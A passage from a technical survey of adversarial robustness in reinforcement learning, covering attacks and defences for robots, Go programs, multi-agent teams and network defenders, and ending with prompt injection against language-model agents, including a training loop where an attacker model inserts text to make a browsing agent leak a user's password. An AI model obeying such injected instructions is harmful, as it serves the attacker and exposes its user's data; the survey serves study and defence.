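$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the policy could be tricked into in the next state. Q-learning uses a similar target, but with the best of all actions instead of the worst in this set. The policy's updates raise both the ordinary and the worst-case estimates, and the developer sets the balance between them. WocaR also penalises unsteady actions, most heavily in states where the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball is close to the agent's paddle in the video game Pong.

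The layer-by-layer calculation can make the set of actions too large but never too small. In theory, WocaR may therefore overestimate the damage an attack can do, whereas a learned adversary that misses the worst attack leads to an underestimate.

Liang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots, including Hopper and the four-legged Ant. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA with a more efficient adversary that can use the agent's network. The "worst attack" columns give the lowest average score under five kinds of disturbance, two of which are learned attacks. For each learned attack, the researchers trained 100 adversaries and reported the most damaging one.

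| Training | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, worst attack | Hopper, hours | Ant, no attack | Ant, worst attack | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 | 160 | not given | 5,687 | −2,580 | not given |
| Steadiness penalty only | 3,705 | 856 | 3.0 | 4,292 | −1,296 | 8.9 |
| ATLA | 3,291 | 1,232 | 5.6 | 5,359 | 220 | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 5.2 | 5,469 | 2,986 | 12.3 |
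| WocaR | 3,616 | 2,390 | 2.3 | 5,596 | 3,164 | 8.7 |

WocaR took 2 million training steps on Hopper and 7.5 million on Ant, compared with 5 million and 10 million for each of the methods with a learned adversary. When PA-ATLA was also limited to 7.5 million steps on Ant, its worst score there dropped to 1,765. Another passage in the paper gives shorter training times for Ant, 4 hours for WocaR and at least 7 for the ATLA methods, but WocaR needs less training on either set of figures.

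For each method, Liang and colleagues chose one agent with middling performance out of 30, so the scores don't show how much results vary between training runs. This matters on Ant, where WocaR's lead over PA-ATLA is small.

On Walker2D, the PA-ATLA agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR agent learned to lower its body. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping agent had overfitted to its adversary.

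WocaR agents are still far from safe. In the Atari game RoadRunner, the WocaR agent scored 44,156 with accurate images and 8,239 under the strongest attack. That is a loss of more than four-fifths, though the agent still did better than one trained with the steadiness penalty alone, which scored 5,516. Other researchers have since attacked WocaR agents in new ways, so these scores are not a true worst case. The method also assumes small changes spread over the observation, and Liang and colleagues leave other attacks, such as a conspicuous patch on part of an image, to future work.

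### Changing the robot's physics

The adversary can also change the world itself. Pinto and colleagues' adversaries pushed on a robot's body in the hope that this would prepare it for errors in friction and mass. Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), changed these properties directly. Their model of a physical system has three places where a disturbance can enter:

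$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t;\, \mu) + \nu_t, \qquad o_t = g(s_t) + \omega_t$$

The adversary can alter physical properties $\mu$, such as mass and friction, shift the true state by $\nu_t$, or falsify the observation by $\omega_t$. (Here $\nu_t$ is not the adversary function of the state-adversarial model.) To keep the changes physically plausible, each property had to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value, and every shifted state had to be one the robot could be in.

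Mandlekar and colleagues used the gradient of the policy's output to calculate changes that push the policy towards using more force, since violent movements can destabilise a robot. Huang and colleagues' one-step attack moved every pixel by the same amount, but equal changes to an angle and a speed aren't comparable, so Mandlekar and colleagues scaled each change with the gradient. To calculate a gradient for mass, they had to add the mass to the policy's input, although a real robot usually can't measure such values.

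Mandlekar and colleagues began training without disturbances and increased their frequency every 200 iterations. They found that the agents did not learn without this gradual increase. Results still varied so much that they trained 15 agents of each kind and compared only the one with the best learning curve from each group.

On the pole-balancing task, an agent trained with calculated nudges withstood random nudges at every frequency tested, while an agent trained with random nudges got worse as they became more frequent. Against calculated nudges, the agent trained with them did better at the frequencies it had trained on, but the agent trained with random nudges did better at higher frequencies.

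For changes to the physics, both kinds of training produced much more robust agents than ordinary training, but it wasn't clear that calculating the changes was substantially better than choosing them at random. This may be partly because the two treatments were so similar, since each calculated change started as a random one and then moved in the harmful direction. A developer worried only about wrong masses and friction values may therefore do nearly as well with domain randomisation.

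Mandlekar and colleagues also tested whether using less force is a simple sign of robustness, since in linear systems a controller that already uses most of its available force has little left to correct an error. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced the average effort for the pendulum, from 1.41 to 0.015, and for Walker2D, but more than doubled it for Hopper.

### Changes chosen with the agent's value estimate

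Gradients can make better use of the simulator if they take the future into account. Many learning algorithms already train a critic, $V(x)$, to estimate the return that follows an observation $x$. In research that preceded the 2024 survey led by the same author, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the critic to choose changes to the surroundings:

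$$x' = x - \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla V(x)}{\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert}$$

One method finds an observation $x'$ that is close to the real one but that the critic rates as worse, then moves the simulator to a state that would actually produce $x'$. In a highway simulator, for example, it shifts the positions and speeds of nearby cars so that the agent has to drive out of a situation it rates as dangerous. The developer must know which parts of the simulator correspond to which parts of the observation, but only during training.

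The agents trained in light traffic and then drove in traffic twice as dense. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, agents trained with the critic's changes drove about as far as agents trained in the dense traffic. Agents trained against a learned adversary, which mixed its latest strategy with an average of its earlier ones, drove 1,600 metres. Rewarding that adversary for making smaller changes raised the distance to 2,000 metres, still significantly less than with the critic-guided method. In Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between obstacles, critic-guided training with wide gaps worked better than training with the narrow gaps used in the test. Schott and colleagues suggest that the critic's changes become harder gradually, while an agent trained on the hard version faces its full difficulty from the start.

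Changes based on the policy's own action probabilities did not help on the highway. They put the agent in situations where it was less sure what to do, but where any action would often have been fine.

There are two reasons to discount the critic-guided method's lead. Schott and colleagues compared values of $\varepsilon$ using results from the dense traffic, which a developer preparing for unknown conditions wouldn't have. The learned-adversary method also used half of its steps to train the adversary, so its agents had only one million steps under attack, compared with two million for the critic-guided agents. A separate problem is that a low value from the critic can mean that a situation is impossible rather than hard, and regret-based environment design is meant to distinguish the two.

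### Rearranged kitchens

In the methods above, the adversary intervenes throughout an episode, but a robot's surroundings can also change just once, before it starts work, as when someone tidies a room before it arrives. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, studied this case in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve onion soup. One policy controlled both cooks. Before each game, the adversary could make up to three changes, each placing an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. All of these could happen in normal play, so the task remained achievable.

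The method chooses changes by estimating, from recordings of the agent's games, how much each possible change would lower the probability of the actions the agent took. It excludes changes that appeared often in those games, since unfamiliar ones tend to do more harm.

An agent that can't serve any soup in a changed kitchen earns no reward there and so has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu's defence, called BAT, therefore has two stages. The agent first imitates its own earlier behaviour to learn to act in changed kitchens roughly as it did in the original one. It then continues with reinforcement learning on a mixture of the original kitchen, five changes chosen by the adversary and five random ones. The second stage took 8 million steps, and the original training took 10 million.

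These are the scores averaged over six kitchen layouts:

| Training | Original kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with extra steps | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, against small false observations | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

A few stray onions and dishes almost completely disabled the ordinary agent, even when nobody had chosen them to do harm. Training in varied kitchens, with the same set of starting positions as BAT but without the imitation stage, recovered much of the loss. BAT did better on average and also improved the score in the original kitchen, but it lost more than half of that score when the changes were chosen to do harm. Wang and Liu have not yet tested it in three-dimensional simulators or real kitchens.

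### One cart and three points of attack

These results are hard to compare because the tasks and budgets differ. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) applied disturbances at three points of a single task. In safe-control-gym, a set of simulated robots for testing controllers, the agent moved a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. The disturbances could push the top of the pole, add a force to the agent's command or falsify its sensor readings.

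Glossop used PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP to train agents to balance a pole on a cart, without added noise, and then compared several patterns of disturbance. Changing the readings for only two steps had no visible effect on any agent, even when the change was very large, because false readings do not move the cart and the agent could see its true position again after two steps. When the readings drifted up and down throughout the episode, every agent had trouble balancing the pole and rewards quickly fell to zero. Two-step pulses on the commands made agents fail once they were strong enough, since they moved the cart itself.

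PPO, which was trained without an adversary, was the most robust method overall. When a constant force was added to its commands, its reward dropped only when the force exceeded 5 newtons, a much higher threshold than for the other agents. RARL was best only in some tests, such as random noise on the commands. These scores can mislead, however, because Glossop averaged the reward over the steps before failure. An agent that dropped the pole quickly could score higher than one that kept it up for longer, and this sometimes inflated SAC's scores.

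In another experiment, Glossop added random noise during training as well. Noise in the pushes on the pole slightly improved results at some high noise levels, but agents trained without noise still did best. Noise in the commands brought no general improvement, and noise in the readings reduced the reward to nearly zero. Glossop suggests the networks may have been unable to learn the behaviour of both the cart and the noise, and proposes training without disturbances first. This suggestion is more plausible because Mandlekar and colleagues' agents needed the disturbances to increase gradually.

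### Does robustness carry over?

Developers who prepare a robot for one point of attack would like it to be protected at others too, and some experiments described earlier are encouraging. Agents that Tessler and colleagues trained with altered commands usually coped better with new body masses, and agents that Pinto and colleagues trained against pushes coped better with changed friction. In both cases, the disturbance used in training and the new one have similar physical effects.

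False observations have no direct physical effect, and training on them did little to prepare agents for altered surroundings. Schott and colleagues trained highway driving agents with false observations, then tested them in dense traffic. The agents improved slightly when the false observations had been chosen to change their actions, but not when they had been chosen to look dangerous to the critic. Schott and colleagues explain that these dangerous-looking observations appeared when the road was safe, so the agents learned to treat signs of danger as harmless.

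In Wang and Liu's test, RADIAL agents beat ordinary ones in five of the six layouts under chosen changes to the kitchen, but they scored about a third less in the original kitchens and did much worse than agents trained in varied kitchens. Their training had allowed each number in the observation to change by at most 1/255, and an onion on a counter probably changes the input by far more. With a larger limit, the RADIAL agents might have handled the changed kitchens better, or they might have failed to learn the task at all.

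The RARL and RAP agents in Glossop's experiments had trained against forces chosen to destabilise them, but PPO scored higher than both when the sensor readings contained random noise or a constant error.

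## Hostile and compromised agents

Most of the adversaries so far needed special access to the robot's commands, its sensor readings or the simulator's physics. Another agent in the same environment doesn't need this access, because its ordinary movements change what the robot observes. For example, a pedestrian who can't edit the pixels in a self-driving car's camera image can still change the image by choosing where to stand and how to pose.

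### Opponents that win without playing

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether such behaviour is enough to defeat a trained policy. They use "adversarial policy" to mean an opponent trained to exploit one particular victim. Their attacker could play against the victim without limit and observe its actions, but could not see its weights or edit its observations. The victim did not learn during the attack. This is realistic for safety-critical systems, whose developers usually test a policy and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults.

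As with false observations, finding the most harmful adversary for a frozen victim is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. If the victim chooses action $a_v$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_v(a_v|s)$, the attacker's transition function is

$$T_{\alpha}(s'|s,a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v|s)\, T(s'|s,a_\alpha,a_v)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's own action.

The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained to play two-player games. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend simulates a football penalty, and in Sumo each player tries to stay on its feet longer than the other. The victims had learned by playing against random older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps,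 less than 3% of that, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary learned to block the runner without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To check that the adversary won by being seen, Gleave and colleagues also tested a "masked" runner, which received a fixed, typical starting position in place of its opponent's real one. These are the shares of games that each blocker won:

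| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner handicaps it against a normal blocker but protects it almost completely against the adversary. The runner could therefore have beaten the adversary easily by ignoring what it saw.

Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the victims' losses. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, although such opponents won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues also recorded activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the patterns a normal opponent produced. The adversary produced the least likely patterns under this model, slightly less likely than those from random movement.

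An adversary that falls over in Sumo loses at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent. The attack was much less effective when both players had four-legged Ant bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions in the victim's observation, 15 instead of 24. But four legs may also make a body harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the observation's size.

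### What retraining fixed

Gleave and colleagues then trained the You Shall Not Pass runner further against its adversary, whose win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%. A runner trained further against only the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. When each game randomly used either the adversary or the normal blocker, the runner lost less of this ability, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half.

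The protection did not extend to new attacks. Gleave and colleagues repeated the original procedure against the retrained runners and found adversaries that won at least as often as the first one had. These adversaries also beat the original runner. They still lay on the ground, but they now tripped the runner instead of confusing it from a distance. This is some progress, since an attack that requires physical contact is more limited than one that relies on a strange pose. Gleave and colleagues tried only one round of retraining, but they expect further rounds with a growing pool of opponents to help.

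The results also show a weakness in self-play, which works best when a policy that beats strong opponents also reliably beats weak ones. Here the adversary beats the normal runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the normal runner does better than the masked one against ordinary opponents. Training against older versions of itself, even for a billion steps, may never expose a policy to an opponent that lies down.

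### Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

The simulated athletes played worse than people would, so a more capable policy might have been harder to fool. Go is a good game for testing this because the best programs are far stronger than any human. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. An attacker can only make legal moves. Because every game has a winner and a loser, training a program to withstand hostile opponents need not, in principle, conflict with training it to play well.

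In 2023 Tony Wang and other researchers described an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups. KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is, and the adversary captures it. People can learn to carry out this "cyclic" attack, and novices can easily learn to defend against it.

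Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added the first to the program's official training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the updated KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

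To attack the finished programs, Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries, most of them starting from earlier ones. Their attackers could submit any position to the victim's network and see its output, but could not see the weights. A Go program also plays better when it looks further ahead, so the table shows how many steps of search the defended program used for each move:

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
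|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Of the two attacks on the December 2023 program, the one that won 91% of games got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from capturing one in return. Unlike the other attack, it did not use a ring. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but another retrained cyclic attacker still won more than half of its games against the May version.

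Throughout the nine-round experiment, each KataGo version usually beat all earlier adversaries when it could search at least 16 steps, and later adversaries still beat earlier KataGo versions. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's lasting defenses to its training data, which still included games from every previous round. By contrast, Quick and colleagues' wind-farm controllers trained only against their latest opponent and lost old skills. But KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks. The last adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps, using about a quarter of the computation that had gone into the defended program. Another attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 steps with less than 5% of that computation.

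Both of these attackers used rings again, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside. A person would hardly notice these differences and would defend the same way each time. KataGo seems to have learned each variant separately instead of learning what a ring is. The transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself.

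The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096, and its results had stopped improving. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries used 18 times as much computation as the defence, so a faster way to produce varied attacks would allow many more rounds. The program could also keep learning while people play against it, so that attackers would lose the advantage of a frozen target.

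A human expert reproduced several of the attacks against the defended programs by hand, so these results matter even though few real attackers could query a program's network millions of times. Once one attacker with good access finds a weakness, others can use it without that access.

### How one teammate misleads the others

Agents in a cooperative team work for a shared reward and learn to rely on each other, so a compromised agent, unlike an openly hostile opponent in a game, can do damage by exploiting that reliance. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that falsifying a single agent's observations hurt the team almost as much as controlling its actions directly.

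A compromised agent can cause its teammates to withdraw from a fight just by moving. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) describes battles in StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which each agent controls one unit. In one case, the compromised unit moved down the map and two teammates left the battle, leaving one unit to face three enemies. In another, it moved forward, and two damaged units retreated as if an ally were coming to relieve them.

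*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack in which the attacker controls one agent and uses it to steer its teammates. The attacker doesn't know the teammates' networks or rewards. It trains in a simulator where it can see the whole state, but during the attack it has only its own observations. It also trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions.

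A natural way to measure influence is the mutual information between the attacker's action $a$ and a teammate's next action $b$:

$$I(a;b) = H(b) - H(b|a)$$

$H(b)$ is the uncertainty about the teammate's action, and $H(b|a)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's action is known. Both also take the state and the teammates' current actions as given. An attacker that maximises the mutual information, $H(b) - H(b|a)$, can raise it without doing any harm. If its teammates are about to turn left, it can turn left too. Its action then predicts theirs without changing anything, which lowers $H(b|a)$.

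Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. They also replace the first, since making teammates unpredictable is not the same as making them fail. A second learner, called the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses a harmful target action for each teammate. The attacker's reward is then

$$r_{\text{attack}} = r_{\text{adversary}} + \lambda \sum_i \text{closeness}(\hat b_i, \text{target}_i)$$

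Here $r_{\text{adversary}}$ is the reward for harming the team, $\hat b_i$ is the predicted behaviour of teammate $i$, averaged over the actions the attacker might take, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence. The oracle, which plays no part in the attack itself, learns by trial and error alongside the attacker and receives the same reward for harm, so it learns to set targets that the attacker can bring about.

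In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, this attack split the team into two groups, and the first met the full enemy force while the second was still on its way. The units also stopped concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time. The oracle's targets explain both failures, because they encouraged some units to take a detour and several to shoot at different enemies.

Li and colleagues' attack did more damage than earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them in StarCraft and half with robot bodies in which separate agents control the joints. Their attack drops the second term of the mutual information. This mattered in a test on HalfCheetah, where an attack that kept the term did worse than Gleave and colleagues' simpler method.

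They also attacked ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the others gathered as usual, but under the new attack, one of the others left the group to join it. The new attack scored significantly higher over ten real-world runs with each method. The extra damage was modest, since eight of the ten robots still met, but the result shows that a policy attack trained entirely in simulation can influence real robots.

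### Robustness without listing the threats

To train a team to withstand such attacks, a developer has to decide which members might be compromised. A team of $N$ agents has $2^N - 1$ possible sets of compromised members, which is 1,023 for a team of ten. Training on every set leaves little practice with each, while treating all teammates as hostile leads to overly pessimistic policies.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) proposes training with no adversary at all. It subtracts a penalty from the team's reward at each step:

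$$r_t - \lambda\, I(h_t; a_t)$$

The term $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between what the agents have observed and done so far, $h_t$, and what they do next, $a_t$. A compromised agent can mislead its teammates only through their observations, so it has less influence if their actions depend less on those observations. Agents are still rewarded for paying attention to their observations where this helps with the task. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, maximising this penalised reward also maximises a lower bound on performance across all possible sets of compromised agents.

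To illustrate the penalty, suppose dust is equally likely to lie on the left or right side of a room. Robot A can see which side it is on. Robot B can see only where A goes, and it earns 1 point for choosing the dusty side. If B always follows A, it earns 1 point per trip, but its action carries one full bit of information about what it saw. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalised score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If B follows A on 80% of trips and goes the other way on the rest, it earns an average of 0.8 points per trip, and the mutual information falls to about 0.28 bits. The penalised score is then about 0.66, the highest possible at that $\lambda$.

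If a hacker takes over A and always sends it to the clean side, a robot that always follows earns nothing, while the more sceptical one still earns 0.2 points per trip. When A is reliable, the sceptical robot earns 0.2 points less per trip than the one that always follows. In a larger task, B would have other evidence to use, and the trade-off may be better. The paper reports that with a well-chosen $\lambda$, the penalty slightly improved the team's performance even when there was no attack. In real robot swarms, the method did 14.29% better than the best alternative. The choice of $\lambda$ matters, though, because in the example a value that is too high would make B ignore A almost completely.

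### Training for several kinds of compromised teammate

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, keep the adversary but vary its severity. A compromised agent may do less damage than it could, either because it has a hardware fault or because a hacker wants to stay unnoticed. A team trained only for the worst case may not recognise or handle these milder problems.

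Their method, BATPAL, first trains an ordinary team as a reference. It then measures the severity of an attack by how much it harms that team:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the reference team's expected return without an attack, $V_{\min}$ is its return under the worst attack, and $V$ is its return under the attack being measured. In one StarCraft task with five units per team, the researchers used 15.3 for $V_{\max}$ and 4 for $V_{\min}$. An attack that lowered the return to 10 would have a severity of about 0.47.

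BATPAL divides severity into $K$ equal bands, usually four, and trains one adversary for each. The adversary does as much harm as it can to the team in training while its severity against the reference team stays within its band. This requires running two simulations side by side, one with each team. If $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest reference returns allowed in the band, the adversary minimises roughly

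$$V_{\text{team}} - \lambda \log(V_{\text{ref}} - l) - \lambda \log(h - V_{\text{ref}})$$

As the reference return approaches either edge of the band, the corresponding logarithm falls without limit, so the adversary's penalty keeps growing. In the StarCraft task, the second-mildest band covers reference returns from about 9.7 to 12.5.

The bands keep the training attacks different from each other. Kazari and Dán prove that two attacks with very different severities must involve different behaviour. They also prove that if a team prepares for the worst attack in band $k$ but faces another attack from the same band, the return it loses is at most $k/K$ of the gap between $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$. This limit is the whole gap when there is a single band, and a quarter of the gap in the mildest of four bands. The proof assumes that the agents can see the full state and know which band they face.

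In practice the team doesn't know which agents are compromised or how severely, so each agent estimates this from past observations using a recurrent network, a type of network with memory. The policy receives the estimate as an additional input. EIR-MAPPO, the method from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, also estimates which teammate is compromised, but trains only against worst-case adversaries.

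Kazari and Dán tested the teams against three adversaries that none of them had met in training. One simply minimised the team's reward. The other two also tried to behave normally so that they would be hard to detect, and the last put more weight on this. These are the shares of battles won in the StarCraft task with five units per team:

| Training | No attack | Pure harm | Some stealth | More stealth |
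|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MAPPO) | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| RAP, several worst-case adversaries | 94% | 20% | 21% | 74% |
| Gen-Maxmin, hostile half of the time | 98% | 22% | 12% | 57% |
| EIR-MAPPO | 96% | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 71% |
| Trained for this attack and told of it | 100% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. The teams in the last row knew what they faced, so their results give a practical upper limit. Among the methods without this knowledge, BATPAL did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons with new adversaries across four tasks, and its performance was not noticeably worse when there was no attack. Its advantage was much smaller in some tasks. In a larger StarCraft scenario with ten units on its side, for example, BATPAL won 89% of battles under the purely harmful attack, compared with 79% for the next best method.

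Kazari and Dán's main results do not support their further claim that BATPAL almost always outperforms the other methods even against the attacks those methods trained on. Across three rival methods and four tasks, BATPAL did better in seven of these comparisons and worse in five. For example, against the adversary Gen-Maxmin trained on, Gen-Maxmin won 64% of the five-unit battles and BATPAL won 50%. A developer who knows exactly which attack to expect may therefore do better by training for it.

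In StarCraft, removing the estimate of the adversary's type cut BATPAL's win rate under the purely harmful attack from 72% to 33%. A team trained with the correct type as input, instead of an estimate, won 34%, about the same as with no estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type label gives the severity of an attack but not its behaviour, so it helps less with a new attack. In MPE-Spread, a simpler task in which three agents have to spread out, both changes made less difference, and the correct label helped against one of the stealthy adversaries.

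Replacing the banded adversaries with four fixed ones, chosen for variety, lowered the StarCraft win rate against the first stealthy adversary from 52% to 14%, so variety alone was not enough in StarCraft. In MPE-Spread, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.59, where 1 is the normal score.

BATPAL is not much slower than its rivals, taking 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training, depending on the task, compared with 2.0 to 3.9 times for the others. Larger groups of compromised agents are a bigger problem. Kazari and Dán trained a team of ten for attacks by three members at once, which requires practice with many different combinations. With two compromised members and a purely harmful attack, the team won 32% of battles. With three, neither BATPAL nor the two methods compared with it won any. Winning may have been impossible with three of the ten units working for the other side, so the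 results do not show whether the training failed.

### Simulated intruders in computer networks

In network defence, the hostile agent is a hacker. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) reviews CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in which a "blue" agent defends a simulated computer network from a "red" intruder. Of the challenge's two scripted intruders, B-Line heads directly for its target, while Meander moves through the network more gradually.

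The two call for different defences. Kiely and colleagues found that the defenders' strategies changed with the intruder's strategy. The best submissions were hierarchical, with a controller that chose among several specialised policies. One of the top two entries trained one expert against B-Line and another against Meander, then used a simple rule to choose between them. The agent of Havens and colleagues also switched between policies, but its controller reacted to rewards that were lower than expected.

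*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its hierarchy of specialist policies, each trained against one of two intruders, outperformed each of its component policies and overcame the limits of training against a single adversary. Such a hierarchy might be expected to do only about as well as the right specialist for each intruder. Its lead over the components is less surprising if they were compared over both intruders, since each specialist would do badly against the one it had not trained for.

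*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) provides a more direct test, in which some defenders trained against only one of the intruders and then faced both. The defender trained only against Meander scored slightly lower against it than a defender trained against both intruders. The paper concludes that training against B-Line had taught the second defender a more general policy, which also worked better against Meander. If this holds up, adding a second simulated intruder can help even when only one type of attack is likely. However, the difference was small, and the test involved only two intruders.

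The same paper tested its defenders against intruders they had not faced in training, and they did about as well as an earlier hierarchical agent. These tests are easier than the ones KataGo failed, because a scripted intruder follows its rules whatever the defender does. An attacker who could practise against a frozen copy of the defender, as Gleave and colleagues' adversaries did, might find weaknesses that B-Line and Meander would never reach. Even an unsophisticated attacker may be unfamiliar to the defender. The paper gives the example of a defender trained only against automated intruders that then faces a human, who works more slowly.

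## Hostile text for language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model reads the user's request and the latest output from its tools, then writes a tool call. The text it reads is its observation, and the tool call is its action. The environment consists of web pages, files and messages, much of it written by strangers. *SecPO* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who wrote a malicious title for an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

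### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that an agent will process, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. Researchers call the injection indirect when the instructions arrive through a tool's output, such as a web page or an email. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

Prompt injection works because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the network strictly separates instructions from information. The attacker needs no access to the agent's weights or software and only has to put text where the agent will read it. The simulated wrestler that won by lying down similarly affected its opponent only through what the opponent saw.

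A limit on the attacker's changes is harder to define for text than for images. Huang and colleagues could cap the change to each pixel, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable shifts in a model's behaviour. Developers instead limit where the hostile text may appear and how many attempts the attacker gets.

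An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because the user may have asked it to follow the steps in that file. It has to accept some instructions and resist others, much as a robot should accept its owner's override and resist a saboteur's.

### Training the attacker and the agent together

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, built a training loop for this problem, called ARLAS. The agent works in a simulated web browser on tasks such as booking the cheapest flight. It also holds made-up private data about its user, including a password. At each step, an attacker model reads the task and the page and writes a passage, which the simulator inserts at a random line. The agent reads the altered page and chooses a tool call, such as clicking a button. The episode ends when the agent leaks any of the private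 data, completes the task, or fails to complete it within five steps. Both models then receive a reward:

| How the episode ends | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails without a leak | −1 | −1 |

The last row means this game is not quite zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that. The attacker gains nothing by making the page so confusing that nobody could book a flight, and the agent gains nothing by refusing to act. However, the agent's penalty for a leak is no larger than its penalty for a missed booking. A developer who considers a stolen password worse than an unbooked flight would need to increase the penalty for leaks.

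*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the attacker writes the whole task, including the user's request and the tool descriptions. The agent's reward combines safety and usefulness, and the attacker receives the negative of the agent's average reward. On its own, this rule would also reward the attacker for writing an impossible task, which is the problem regret-based methods try to avoid.

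A language model needs some skill before it can attack anything, whereas Pinto and colleagues could start their robot's adversary from random weights because even a random push moves the robot. *MAGIC* (2026) trains a model to resist jailbreaks by alternately freezing the attacker and the defender. An ordinary chat model often refused to write attacks, so the method first teaches the attacker with examples. ARLAS also starts with examples. Larger models played 10,000 episodes, and the attacker and the agent each learned to imitate the episodes in which its side had succeeded.

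Reinforcement learning then used 128 tasks with 16 episodes each. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each episode's reward $r$ with the others from the same task:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

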